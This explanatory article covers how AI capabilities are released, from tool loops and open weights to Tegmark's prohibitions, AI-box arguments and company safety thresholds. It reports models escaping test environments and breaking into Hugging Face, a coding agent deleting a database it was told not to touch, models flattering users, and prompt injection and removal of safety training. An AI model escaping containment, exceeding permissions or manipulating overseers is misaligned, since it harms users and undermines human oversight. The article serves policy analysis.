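# When is it unsafe to release an AI capability? Code writing, tool use, internet access and public APIs

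## What is released when an AI capability is released

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a great deal of writing and computer code, that takes in text and produces text. The best current models can write software, find faults in existing software and work through long technical problems. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models and must decide whether each one may run the code it writes, open web pages or log in to accounts. They must also decide whether the public can use it, and if so, whether it runs on the company's computers or is available as a file to download. A careless decision could help a criminal break into a hospital's network, or let a program accidentally delete a customer's records. An overcautious decision leaves programmers, researchers and the people who defend networks without a useful tool.

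People use the phrase "releasing a capability" for three different things: changing what a model can do, what it is allowed to access, or who can use it.

### Capability, permission and release condition

*Capability* is what a model can do when somebody competent tests it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the word for the abilities a system has under ideal conditions, when testers draw them out well and give it enough resources. A *permission* is something a deployed model is allowed to use, such as a program that runs code, a network connection, a folder of files or a password. The *release condition* is who can access the model and how.

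The *Playbook* further divides permissions, in the broad sense, into the technical means of doing something and the authorisation to do it. For example, a model might have a working connection to a social media site that lets it read posts, but no authorisation to publish any.

Two identical models can carry different risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) contrasts a model in an isolated test environment with the same model exchanging messages with users and operating tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, similarly distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. The report also distinguishes "deployment" (putting a system to use) from "release" (giving others access to the model).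 A company can deploy a model in its own offices without releasing it.

Capability and permission can't be separated completely. The *Playbook* points out that how close a system comes to its maximum capability depends partly on the tools it has. A test result therefore describes a model together with the tools the testers gave it.

### How a text generator comes to act

A model that only produces text can still send an e-mail or delete a file, because other software does the sending and deleting. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, describes the arrangement:

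1. The programmer gives the model a list of tools, with a description of each and the form a request for it should take.
2. The model writes a structured request in place of an ordinary answer: the name of a tool, say "read file", and the name of the file.
3. Ordinary software recognises the request and executes it, either on the customer's machine or on Anthropic's servers.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation and feeds the whole of it back to the model, which writes either another request or a final answer.

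*Tool use* is any pass through this loop. *Code execution* is tool use in which the tool is a program that runs whatever code the model has written. This tool is far more general than one with a fixed function because it can do anything the machine running it allows. *Network access* means that the software executing the requests can reach other computers. It ranges from a search service that returns pages to an unrestricted connection. An *agent* is a model that repeats the loop many times to pursue a goal, with little human input in between.

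AI systems vary in how much human input they need. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a five-level scale. A system at the first level only answers prompts. At the second, it uses tools within a single turn, with human confirmation. At the third, it carries out plans with human checkpoints, and at the fourth, it works for extended periods with delegated authority. At the fifth, it can acquire resources, start further agents or change its own deployment.

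Whoever runs the software around a model sets most of its permissions, and this is often not the developer. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that customers define and run in their own programs. Customers can add tools even to a text-only model by writing a program that extracts commands from its replies and runs them. Offering programmers only a text interface therefore makes tool use less convenient and somewhat less reliable but doesn't really prevent it. The loss of reliability arises because Anthropic, for example, trains its models on particular tools, which they then handle better.

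### Four release conditions

"Open" and "closed" are too coarse to describe access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels, and the *International AI Safety Report* lists seven. For a dangerous capability, four kinds of access capture most of what matters, and they differ mainly in what the developer can still do after release.

| Release condition | Who can use the model | Monitor | Refuse | Withdraw | Repair |
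|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff and systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted access | Users whom the developer has vetted | Yes, within the contract | Yes, both requests and applicants | Yes | Yes |
| Public API | Anyone who signs up | Yes, within the contract | Yes, both requests and accounts | Yes, for future use | Yes, for everyone at once |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | No | Only through training that users can undo | No | Only with a new version that users may ignore |

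*Internal use* leaves the developer with every means of controlling the model, though outsiders learn little about how it uses them. A model used only internally can still affect the outside world. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped internal test environments and broke into part of a major online repository of AI code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays reporting by CyberScoop. A model could also be stolen, and a thief who copied it could run it without any of the developer's restrictions. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of such theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

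Under *trusted access*, a developer also gives the capability to outsiders, whom it approves one by one. OpenAI's Daybreak programme does this for cybersecurity work. Applicants supply extra identification and describe their professional use, though OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that these checks will not prevent all misuse. OpenAI keeps some safeguards and refusals in place for members, who may not pass their access on to their own customers.

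A *public API* gives access to anyone who registers. An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another, and the model stays on the developer's servers. A public chat service such as ChatGPT leaves the developer in much the same position. According to Toh and Jain, a host can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, cut off an account, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Developers have used these powers. In April 2025 OpenAI reverted to an earlier version of its GPT-4o model after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). In June 2026 Anthropic took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a US government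 directive. Two weeks later it restored Mythos 5 to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

Even a provider that hosts its own model cannot always investigate how it was used or undo its effects. Some business customers have "zero data retention" terms, under which the provider discards their data immediately after processing it, leaving no stored conversations to investigate later. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI is previewing to monitor for risky activity under such terms. Withdrawing a model stops future use, but it does not take back a program the model has already written or a rival model that someone has trained on its answers, a technique known as distillation.

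A developer who releases a model with *open weights* publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with the file can run the model. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but nobody can reach the copies on private machines. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month, which the company has no comparable way to withdraw. Filters shipped with the weights are trivial to switch off. Refusals trained into the weights last longer, but users can train them out. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites work in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to their own purposes. Developers have to build in any lasting protection before publication, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data,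 a method for which Casper and colleagues report mixed results.

### One coding model, four arrangements

Suppose a company has a model that writes good software and offers it to the public as **text only**. A user describes a program and receives code, then has to copy it, run it and work out why it fails. Beginners, including inexperienced criminals, can attempt things they could not before. The code has no effect on the outside world until a person chooses to run it, but this protection is weaker than it sounds because people run code they have not read.

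Next the company adds an **isolated code interpreter**, which runs code in a sandbox, a closed-off machine with no connection to the outside. When the code fails, the model receives the error message and corrects the fault in the next version. People who cannot debug, including attackers, therefore get working programs, though an attacker must still move the finished program out of the sandbox and use it against someone. As long as the isolation holds, the model's own errors can damage little beyond the files the user has put in the sandbox.

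The company then gives the model **internet access and passwords**, often together. An internet connection lets the model fetch documentation, install software and send data out. A password lets it act in someone's name, for instance by changing a live website or writing to a firm's customers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes a more serious case, in which a system that can create cloud accounts and manage their credentials can allocate computing resources to itself or widen its own privileges. Users can now hand over whole jobs, and malicious users can have the model carry out an attack rather than only supply parts of it. The model's errors now affect live systems, possibly before the user knows that anything has run. Even someone without an account can plant instructions in a web page for the model to read and follow, an attack known as prompt injection.

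Finally the company publishes the model as **downloadable weights**. The capability is the same as before, but the download doesn't include an interpreter, a connection or passwords. The downloader supplies those, and so makes every decision about permissions that the company used to make. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to anyone, and a small research group can study its internals or adapt it to a minority language. Someone the company had banned can also run it and remove its refusals. Toh and Jain cite work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

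These arrangements can't be ranked on a single scale of danger. A criminal who has a model's weights on his computer would still have to steal other people's passwords, perhaps with the model's help. A hosted agent that has a firm's passwords may be useless to criminals if the host monitors it well, yet may be more likely than the criminal's copy to wreck that firm's records.

### Misuse and unauthorised action

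*Misuse* is harm that a person does with a model's help. As Sienicki and Sienicki observe, the model may work exactly as its makers intended while the user intends harm. *Unauthorised action* is anything the model does beyond what its user or developer allowed. The *Playbook* mentions a coding system that wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Checking the customer's identity would not have helped, because no criminal was involved.

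A test for safe release can easily suit one of these and miss the other. Vetting users guards against misuse, but it would not have prevented the escapes from OpenAI's test environments, which involved no outside users. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines its capability thresholds for misuse by how far access would increase someone's ability to cause severe harm "relative to existing tools". That comparison is useful for assessing a would-be attacker, but it has little bearing on the wiped database, because the owner's loss is the same whether or not other programs could have deleted it. Cutting permissions limits what a model can do without being asked, but it can miss misuse, because a text-only model can still give a poisoner good advice.

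*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites several studies in which agents often complied with harmful requests more readily than the same models did as chatbots. If that holds generally, giving a model tools raises the risk of misuse as well as of unauthorised action, and its refusal rate in conversation is a poor guide to how it will behave as an agent.

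### When each grant arrived

- **2020, hosted API.** On 11 June OpenAI (2020) opened a "text in, text out" interface to its GPT-3 models, at first as a private beta for approved customers.
- **2021, code models and web browsing.** OpenAI began offering Codex, a model for writing code, to outside developers. In December it described WebGPT, a research model that answered questions by searching the web.
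- **2023, plugins.** In March OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to outside services, along with a web browser and a code interpreter.
- **2024, computer use.** In October Anthropic released a test version of Claude that could operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

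## The view that powerful AI should not be given code, the internet or a public API

Some researchers think that developers should never grant certain permissions to a powerful AI, however well it does in tests. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, put this view into a short list in April 2023, a month after OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to outside services. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an opinion article for TIME, offered a "Don't-do-list" for powerful AI:

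- "Don't teach it to code", because coding helps an AI to improve itself repeatedly.
- "Don't connect it to the internet", because it should learn only the minimum it needs to help people, and not how to manipulate them or gain power.
- "Don't give it a public API", so that malicious people cannot use it inside their own programs.
- "Don't start an arms race", because a race rewards everyone for putting speed ahead of safety.

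Tegmark presented these rules as the conventional wisdom of the past on how to avoid an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability. He added that the industry had already broken all of them. The list is narrower than a general test of safe release because he did not offer it as protection against ordinary crime or accidents, though the rule about APIs would hinder criminals too.

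### The reasoning behind the rules

The rule about code is based on an argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Tegmark quotes. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. It could then build a better machine, which could build a better one still. AI systems are largely software, so a model that writes good software has one of the skills this process needs. Tegmark expects each round to involve fewer people until it involves none, when a doubling that now takes years might take weeks or hours.

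In a podcast interview with Lex Fridman, *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake* (2023), he said that the systems he fears will look nothing like a large language model. He worries that people, or the models themselves, will use current technology to invent those systems. But this argument depends on more than a model's ability to code. Writing a web page is much easier than inventing a better method of training AI, and the rule treats both alike.

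Tegmark has given two reasons for keeping AI off the internet. In TIME he was concerned about what it would learn there. In the Fridman interview he was concerned that it could visit websites, download things on its own, talk to people and, if it needed more computing power, rent some in the cloud with money earned from its services. Cutting the connection limits what a model can reach, but a model trained on text from the web has already learned whatever that text contains about people. To address the concern in TIME, developers would also have to filter the training data.

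In the Fridman interview, Tegmark says the AI researcher Stuart Russell goes further, arguing that developers should never teach AI anything about humans, especially about human psychology and manipulation. Tegmark's example is that an AI could learn all it needs to cure cancer without reading the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on cognitive biases. A system skilled at manipulation might eventually persuade people to let it escape their safety precautions. Tegmark thinks companies broke Russell's rule before chatbots, with social media algorithms that learned to keep people looking at the screen by making them angry. It is hard to see how a general-purpose assistant could follow the rule, since a model that tutors children or drafts letters has to anticipate how people will respond.

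A public API matters because customers can add the tools that a developer left out of its own product. People were already doing this by the spring of 2023 with AutoGPT, according to *The case for halting AI development*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of Tegmark's interview. AutoGPT had GPT-4 prompt itself and gave it a makeshift long-term memory. In his article, Tegmark also mentions users who had set GPT-4 to work on self-improving AI, in one case with the declared aim of destroying humanity. The list has no entry for open weights, but according to the forum summary, he thought GPT-4 was already too dangerous to make open-source.

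The rule against an arms race applies to companies and doesn't withhold anything from a model. Such a race helps to explain why companies break the other rules. Tegmark thought their leaders meant well, but that commercial and geopolitical pressure made it hard for them to slow down and that none could pause alone.

### The older debate about isolation

The idea of withholding access is much older than chatbots. People hearing for the first time that an advanced AI might be dangerous often asked why its makers couldn't keep it isolated inside a computer. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, gave what he called the standard reply, that humans are not secure systems and a superintelligence would persuade somebody to let it out, if it did not find a more creative way. He had devised a role-playing game, the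 AI-box experiment, to make this point.

In the AI box game, two people talk by text for two hours. One plays the AI and the other plays a gatekeeper, who wins by not releasing the AI before time runs out. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* gives the main rules: the AI's player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, the gatekeeper must keep talking, and a release counts only if it is knowing and voluntary. Yudkowsky once won a game in which his opponent had staked $20 and he had staked nothing.

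A win of this kind shows that an argument can persuade a gatekeeper, but it is weak evidence of how often a real one would give way. The volunteers had a few dollars at stake and knew that no actual AI would be released. But an ordinary person played the AI, and the worry is about a system that is far more persuasive.

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the most restricted AI that would still be useful, an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. The paper considers physical isolation, the risk that the oracle would manipulate its questioners, which questions are safe to ask, and how to design its goals. It finds that even this narrow arrangement presents considerable challenges. A text-only chatbot resembles a weak oracle, and restricting either one to answering questions has the same basic limitation as a safety measure, because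 people act on the answers.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares build their case on that limitation in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* (2025). They imagine an AI that may talk only to one person, Alice, who hopes to get miraculous new technology from it. Alice will have to carry out many steps that she does not fully understand, so the AI can act on the world through her. They argue that an AI that cannot affect the world at all is safe but useless, and that its owners lose the safety as soon as they start to use it. If they are right, Tegmark's list would also fail against a superintelligence, because the AI could still act through its answers. The argument has less force for weaker systems, since a competent programmer can read a hundred lines of code from a current model and decide whether to run them.

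Yudkowsky and Soares now regard the whole debate as "rather quaint", because developers are not trying to isolate their models. By their account, companies make every effort to connect AI to the internet, and they let it run arbitrary code within limits that regularly fail. They cite research that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks built around language models, 19 of which let an attacker run code on someone else's machine (remote code execution). Even when a model has no internet access during training, the computers that train it do. Smaller firms attach each new model to every tool they can. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to money, since an assistant that reads a customer's e-mail and browses the web earns more than one that does not, and to the fear that a more reckless competitor would overtake any company that held back.

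### The argument against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make a more recent case for prohibition, which does not depend on superintelligence. They work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. They object to systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints", which they place at the top of a five-level scale.

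| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | What functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, how, and whether to go on | What functions exist |
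| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it is running |

At each step up, users and developers give more control to the system. On the first four levels, developers still determine what code the agent can access, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes and runs new code can open security holes that its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that operations that look safe individually can be harmful in combination. An agent given access to a bank account to shop for its owner could also empty the account.

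To reach these conclusions, they collected product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, identified fourteen values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and judged how rising autonomy affects each one. They found that the risk to safety, security, privacy and flexibility grows with autonomy, while for efficiency and assistance both benefits and risks grow. They did not count how often agents at each level cause harm, so this is a structured argument rather than a measurement. Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were flying towards North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. It illustrates the value of a human check, although nobody had given those computers the power to decide whether to fire.

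They recommend semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, and see "no clear benefit" in fully autonomous ones. The line between the two is not entirely clear. Their scale describes the top level as a model that creates and executes new code, which would include the many chatbots that have isolated code interpreters. Their definition in the text adds that the code must go beyond predefined constraints, and a well-built sandbox is such a constraint. On this second reading, a company may let its model run code as long as the sandbox contains it, which is a much milder rule than Tegmark's.

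### The case for a flat rule

A flat prohibition is simple, and outsiders can check much of it. Anyone can find out whether a company offers a public API by trying to sign up, or whether its chatbot writes code by asking it to. If a company claims that its model falls below some threshold of ability, outsiders have to trust the people who ran the tests or get enough access to repeat them. Tests can also miss an ability that the model has, or one that it gains when a customer later supplies a tool the testers never tried. Withholding internet access whatever the tests show gives a company some protection against these errors.

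A rule that everyone can remember may also work without a law. *Where are the red lines for AI?* (von Wendt, 2022) points out that people avoid many things that no law explicitly forbids, such as eating unidentified mushrooms, because they share an understanding that the danger far exceeds the benefit. Von Wendt hopes for a similar understanding about AI. A list of four prohibitions seems easier to share than a set of test procedures, and it leaves less room for argument when a launch is due and a rival is ahead.

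Outsiders can check a company's products, but they can't find out by opening an account whether its staff have connected an unreleased model to the internet.

### Objections and replies

Tegmark's list applies to "powerful AI" but names no level of capability. Read broadly, it would have barred the GPT-3 interface of 2020 and the code-writing models of 2021, which were far too weak to start an intelligence explosion. Tegmark himself said in the interview that GPT-4 was not what terrified him and called it a "baby" technology, yet weeks later he judged that the industry had broken every rule. His reply is that later, stronger systems will use the ideas developers work out on weak ones, so a rule that applies only once a system is obviously dangerous will probably come too late.

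Von Wendt also argues for drawing the line early because an AI need not match people at everything to be dangerous. He imagines a system that cannot recognise an image but is superhuman at strategy and persuasion, and could manipulate people into a nuclear war. These replies justify a margin of safety, but a developer can't work out from them how wide to make it. Deciding which models count as powerful requires measuring capability, so the rule loses part of its advantage over tests.

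Another objection comes from von Wendt's own list of seven properties that could make an AI dangerous: the breadth of its abilities, its complexity, how hard it is to understand, its knowledge of the world, its awareness of its place in that world, its tendency to change over time, and its computing power. He deliberately left out connection to the outside world. He reasons that if an AI would be dangerous with internet access, we should call it dangerous without it, because someone could connect it by accident or on purpose without changing the system itself. People consider dynamite dangerous even without a burning match beside it. He regards cutting the connection as an inherently insecure containment measure.

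A commenter on the post objected to the comparison with dynamite. Dynamite is explosive as soon as it is made, the commenter argued, but a learning system may acquire its most dangerous abilities through long and rich interaction with the outside world, so a connection helps to create the danger as well as release it. Von Wendt answered that he had only meant to show that an inert thing can be dangerous. The two were partly discussing different stages, since the commenter's point is strongest for systems that learn while connected and von Wendt's is strongest for a finished model that somebody may connect later.

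His argument is a good reason not to call a capable model safe just because it is offline, especially if its weights are open, since whoever downloads it decides what to connect it to. But the argument does not show that connecting a model is harmless, just as the danger of dynamite itself does not make it safe to store near matches. For accidents, the connection can matter more than the capability, since even a mediocre coding agent can wipe a database if it has the password.

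Restricting AI in this way would also give up large benefits. A model that cannot write code, look anything up or work inside other people's software lacks much of what customers pay for. Mitchell and colleagues, who favour restriction, expect agents to make people more efficient and perhaps to guide blind users on busy staircases. Tegmark accepts that AI could help to end disease and poverty, but only if its goals match ours, and he compares the objection about lost benefits to refusing to deflect an asteroid because it contains valuable minerals. At the time he wanted a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, which would only have delayed the benefits.

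The asteroid comparison assumes that the system might cause human extinction. If a model plainly could not, banning these uses would certainly sacrifice benefits to prevent an uncertain catastrophe, so the strength of this objection depends on the missing level of capability. Mitchell and colleagues can answer it more easily, because semi-autonomous agents can provide most of the benefits they list. Neither reply helps a company that abstains alone, since its customers can go to a competitor, so Tegmark's list makes sense mainly as a rule for the whole industry.

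### Tegmark's position in 2026

Tegmark returned to the subject in the summer of 2026, after an OpenAI agent hacked its way out of an internal test and into other companies' systems. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he called the incident a "canary in the coal mine", a warning about the more capable systems that companies intend to build, though it had done no enormous harm itself. Instead of repeating the 2023 list, he asked for rules like those for medicines and restaurants, which would require companies to show that a system met safety standards before releasing it. He also wanted a red line "that nobody is allowed to do recursive self-improvement".

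A requirement to demonstrate safety means the company has to show that its AI is safe before the public is exposed to it. Unlike the flat rules, the requirement makes the decision depend on evidence from tests. If it applied only at release, it would not have covered the agent that prompted the interview, because OpenAI was running that agent internally.

The red line on self-improvement serves the same purpose as the old rule against coding but allows models to write software. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that full self-improvement would mean someone pressing a button and coming back to find that one version of ChatGPT had created the next. A company could keep some people involved and still leave most of the work to its models, so a regulator would have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

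## The view that measured capability should decide

Most large AI developers have adopted *if-then commitments*, which let a model write code and use the internet until tests show that it has become dangerous in some specified way. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release, or even development, until they are. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies on severe AI risks, nine of which set capability thresholds.

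Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer would handle it in four steps:

1. **Name the capability.** Here it is advice good enough to give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
2. **Test for it.** Ideally, testers would give novices a laboratory and the model, and compare them with novices who had only textbooks and search engines. Since nobody can safely run that experiment, testers can substitute a harmless organism or, more often, set questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails the easy questions probably can't manage the hard task.
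3. **Leave a buffer.** The developer acts when tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting until it is plainly present.
4. **Apply the safeguards.** The developer releases the model only in a form from which a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice, and stores the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

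People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can accept the same commitment. Those who expect the capability soon can also expect safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than the tests. The rule would not have restricted the GPT-3 interface of 2020, whereas a broad reading of Tegmark's list would have.

### Which capabilities deserve a threshold

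Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives five criteria for choosing tripwire capabilities. The capability should have a plausible way to harm society, and reducing the risk should be difficult enough to need advance planning. Without safeguards, the potential damage should be very high, which he puts at a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing over $10 billion or a nontrivial likelihood of one costing over $100 billion. The description of the capability should be clear enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest practical test of it. The capability should also be one that might emerge fairly soon.

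He doesn't apply these criteria to code writing or internet access. He takes both for granted, since he pictures future AI as a remote worker who can converse, write code, make plans and go online. Neither would make a good threshold by his standards:

| Criterion | Writing code | Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible route to harm | For some code, such as attack programs | Depends on what the model can do once connected |
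| Difficult safeguards | Yes, since attackers and defenders need many of the same skills | Not for a hosted model, which the host can disconnect; yes for open weights |
| Very high damage | Not from most software | Not from a weak model |
| Clear guide to the hardest test | No, since "writing code" covers everything from a web page to an operating system | No, since a connection is a permission and not an ability |
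| Might emerge soon | Already common | Already common |

Code writing is too broad to test, and internet access is the wrong kind of thing to test, but both matter as parts of more specific dangers. Karnofsky proposes six thresholds: helping a non-expert make a weapon of mass destruction, helping a state make far worse ones, making professional persuasion much cheaper, greatly strengthening a state's cyber operations, greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws, and automating or greatly speeding up AI research. To reach at least the last three, a model would need to be able to write code.

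The criteria leave out a lot of ordinary harm. A coding agent that wipes a company's database causes far less than $10 billion of damage, so no threshold of this kind would stop its release. Where a quick and cheap measure would work against such a risk, Karnofsky thinks developers can take it as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible, without waiting for a test. Limiting an agent's access to passwords is often such a measure.

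### The thresholds that companies have set

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the policies of three leading companies. They use OpenAI's version of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and Anthropic's of February to April 2026. In paraphrase, the thresholds are:

| Company and level | Cyber attack | Biology and chemistry | AI research |
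|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Gives a novice meaningful help to make a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, Critical | With tools, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human intervention | Fully automates AI research |
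| Google DeepMind | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates a research team's work |
| Anthropic | None | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon. CB-2: significantly helps expert teams to cause harm far beyond that of COVID-19 | Automates or dramatically speeds up research |

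OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describe the extra harm that would follow. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level for cyber attack without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, for instance if attackers already had equally good tools.

The levels also have different consequences under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards against the harm itself during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

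The wording of the Critical level refers to a "tool-augmented model" for cyber attack and, for biology, to a model that "can be connected to tools and equipment". On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical for cyber attack, explaining that it could find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". The threshold depends on what a model could do if somebody connected it to tools, even if the current product doesn't allow that. A developer therefore cannot bring a model below the threshold by selling it without a code interpreter. Leaving out the interpreter may still count as a safeguard, but the developer has to show that it works.

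OpenAI had not settled what its Critical level required when it announced that Astra might have reached it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, had noted that the company had not yet specified its responses. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required its strictest isolation for all work involving the model, extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and kept many jobs paused until they met the new standard. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the evidence about Astra and because its models had broken into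 Hugging Face in July.

The same post said that OpenAI needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023. In September, OpenAI was still judging Astra by the existing levels. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes two additions. One is safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The other is a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before outsiders get access. At each stage OpenAI asks whether its protections suffice for the model's "capabilities and access".

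That is no longer a rule based on capability alone. OpenAI also now believes that developers should train frontier models, the most advanced ones, without live internet access. This is close to one of Tegmark's prohibitions, but it applies only to training. The Hugging Face incident helps explain the change. Testing whether a model can attack computers with tools requires giving it tools, so a company that waits for test results before restricting a model may run its greatest risk during the test.

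### What the law adds

Annex XIII of the European Union's AI Act lists the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a status that brings extra duties to assess and reduce the risk. The criteria include the model's level of autonomy, the tools it can access, the computing power used to train it and the number of users. European law therefore covers both capability and permission, but it does not specify how much autonomy is too much or which tools pose too great a risk.

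The code of practice that accompanies the Act is more specific. According to METR, companies that sign it must define measurable tiers, based on model capabilities, for each systemic risk they identify, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. A company whose model reached its top tier would have to define a higher one.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law covers risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it lets companies set the thresholds. Anterola and colleagues note that a developer faces a penalty only for breaking its own framework, so it can reduce its risk of a penalty by committing to less. OpenAI addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the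 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

### Two models in April 2026

In April 2026 two companies responded differently to similar test results. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Testers had given both models the same exercise on a cyber range, a simulated corporate network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over.

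| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed | 22 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Full completions | 2 of 10 runs | 6 of 10 runs |
| Formal cyber threshold | OpenAI's High level | None |
| Formal result | Classified as High, with safeguards and trusted access | No procedure under Anthropic's policy |

Anterola and colleagues argue that Mythos Preview would have met OpenAI's definition of High. Anthropic's earlier policy described cyber attacks as a possible danger but left the exact threshold undecided, and the company dropped the category in February 2026. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but it had not set a cyber threshold in advance that required it to do so.

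The six-to-two split in range completions is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview was the stronger model. Both models completed the same number of steps on average, and two equally capable models would produce a split at least this uneven about 17% of the time by chance. An earlier evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute credited Mythos Preview with only three completions. But the comparison between the companies doesn't depend on which model was better, because both models could complete the attack and only one company had a published rule that applied.

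### A common floor

To prevent such differences, Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for every company, which each could make stricter. A model would need extra safeguards if it could complete the whole 32-step attack at all. They chose this threshold because no model from before 2026 had completed the attack, so a company would find it harder to dispute than an arbitrary success rate such as 5%. They also fix the test software and set the computing budget at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), since models get further when they can work for longer.

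A single success might be a fluke, so the paper bases the rule on a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the observed results reasonably well. Testers choose the number of runs beforehand and calculate an exact version called the Clopper–Pearson interval. The safeguards apply if its lower end is above zero. Anterola and colleagues intend this to keep the decision from depending "on a single noisy draw".

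The rule does not achieve that. If a model succeeds once in *n* runs, the lower end *p* of the usual 95% interval is the success rate at which the chance of at least one success is 2.5%:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.025

For ten runs, *p* is about 0.0025. It stays above zero however many runs the testers make. The lower end is zero only when the model never succeeds.

| Full completions in 10 runs | 95% interval for the true success rate | Do safeguards apply? |
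|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.31 | No |
| 1 | 0.0025 to 0.45 | Yes |
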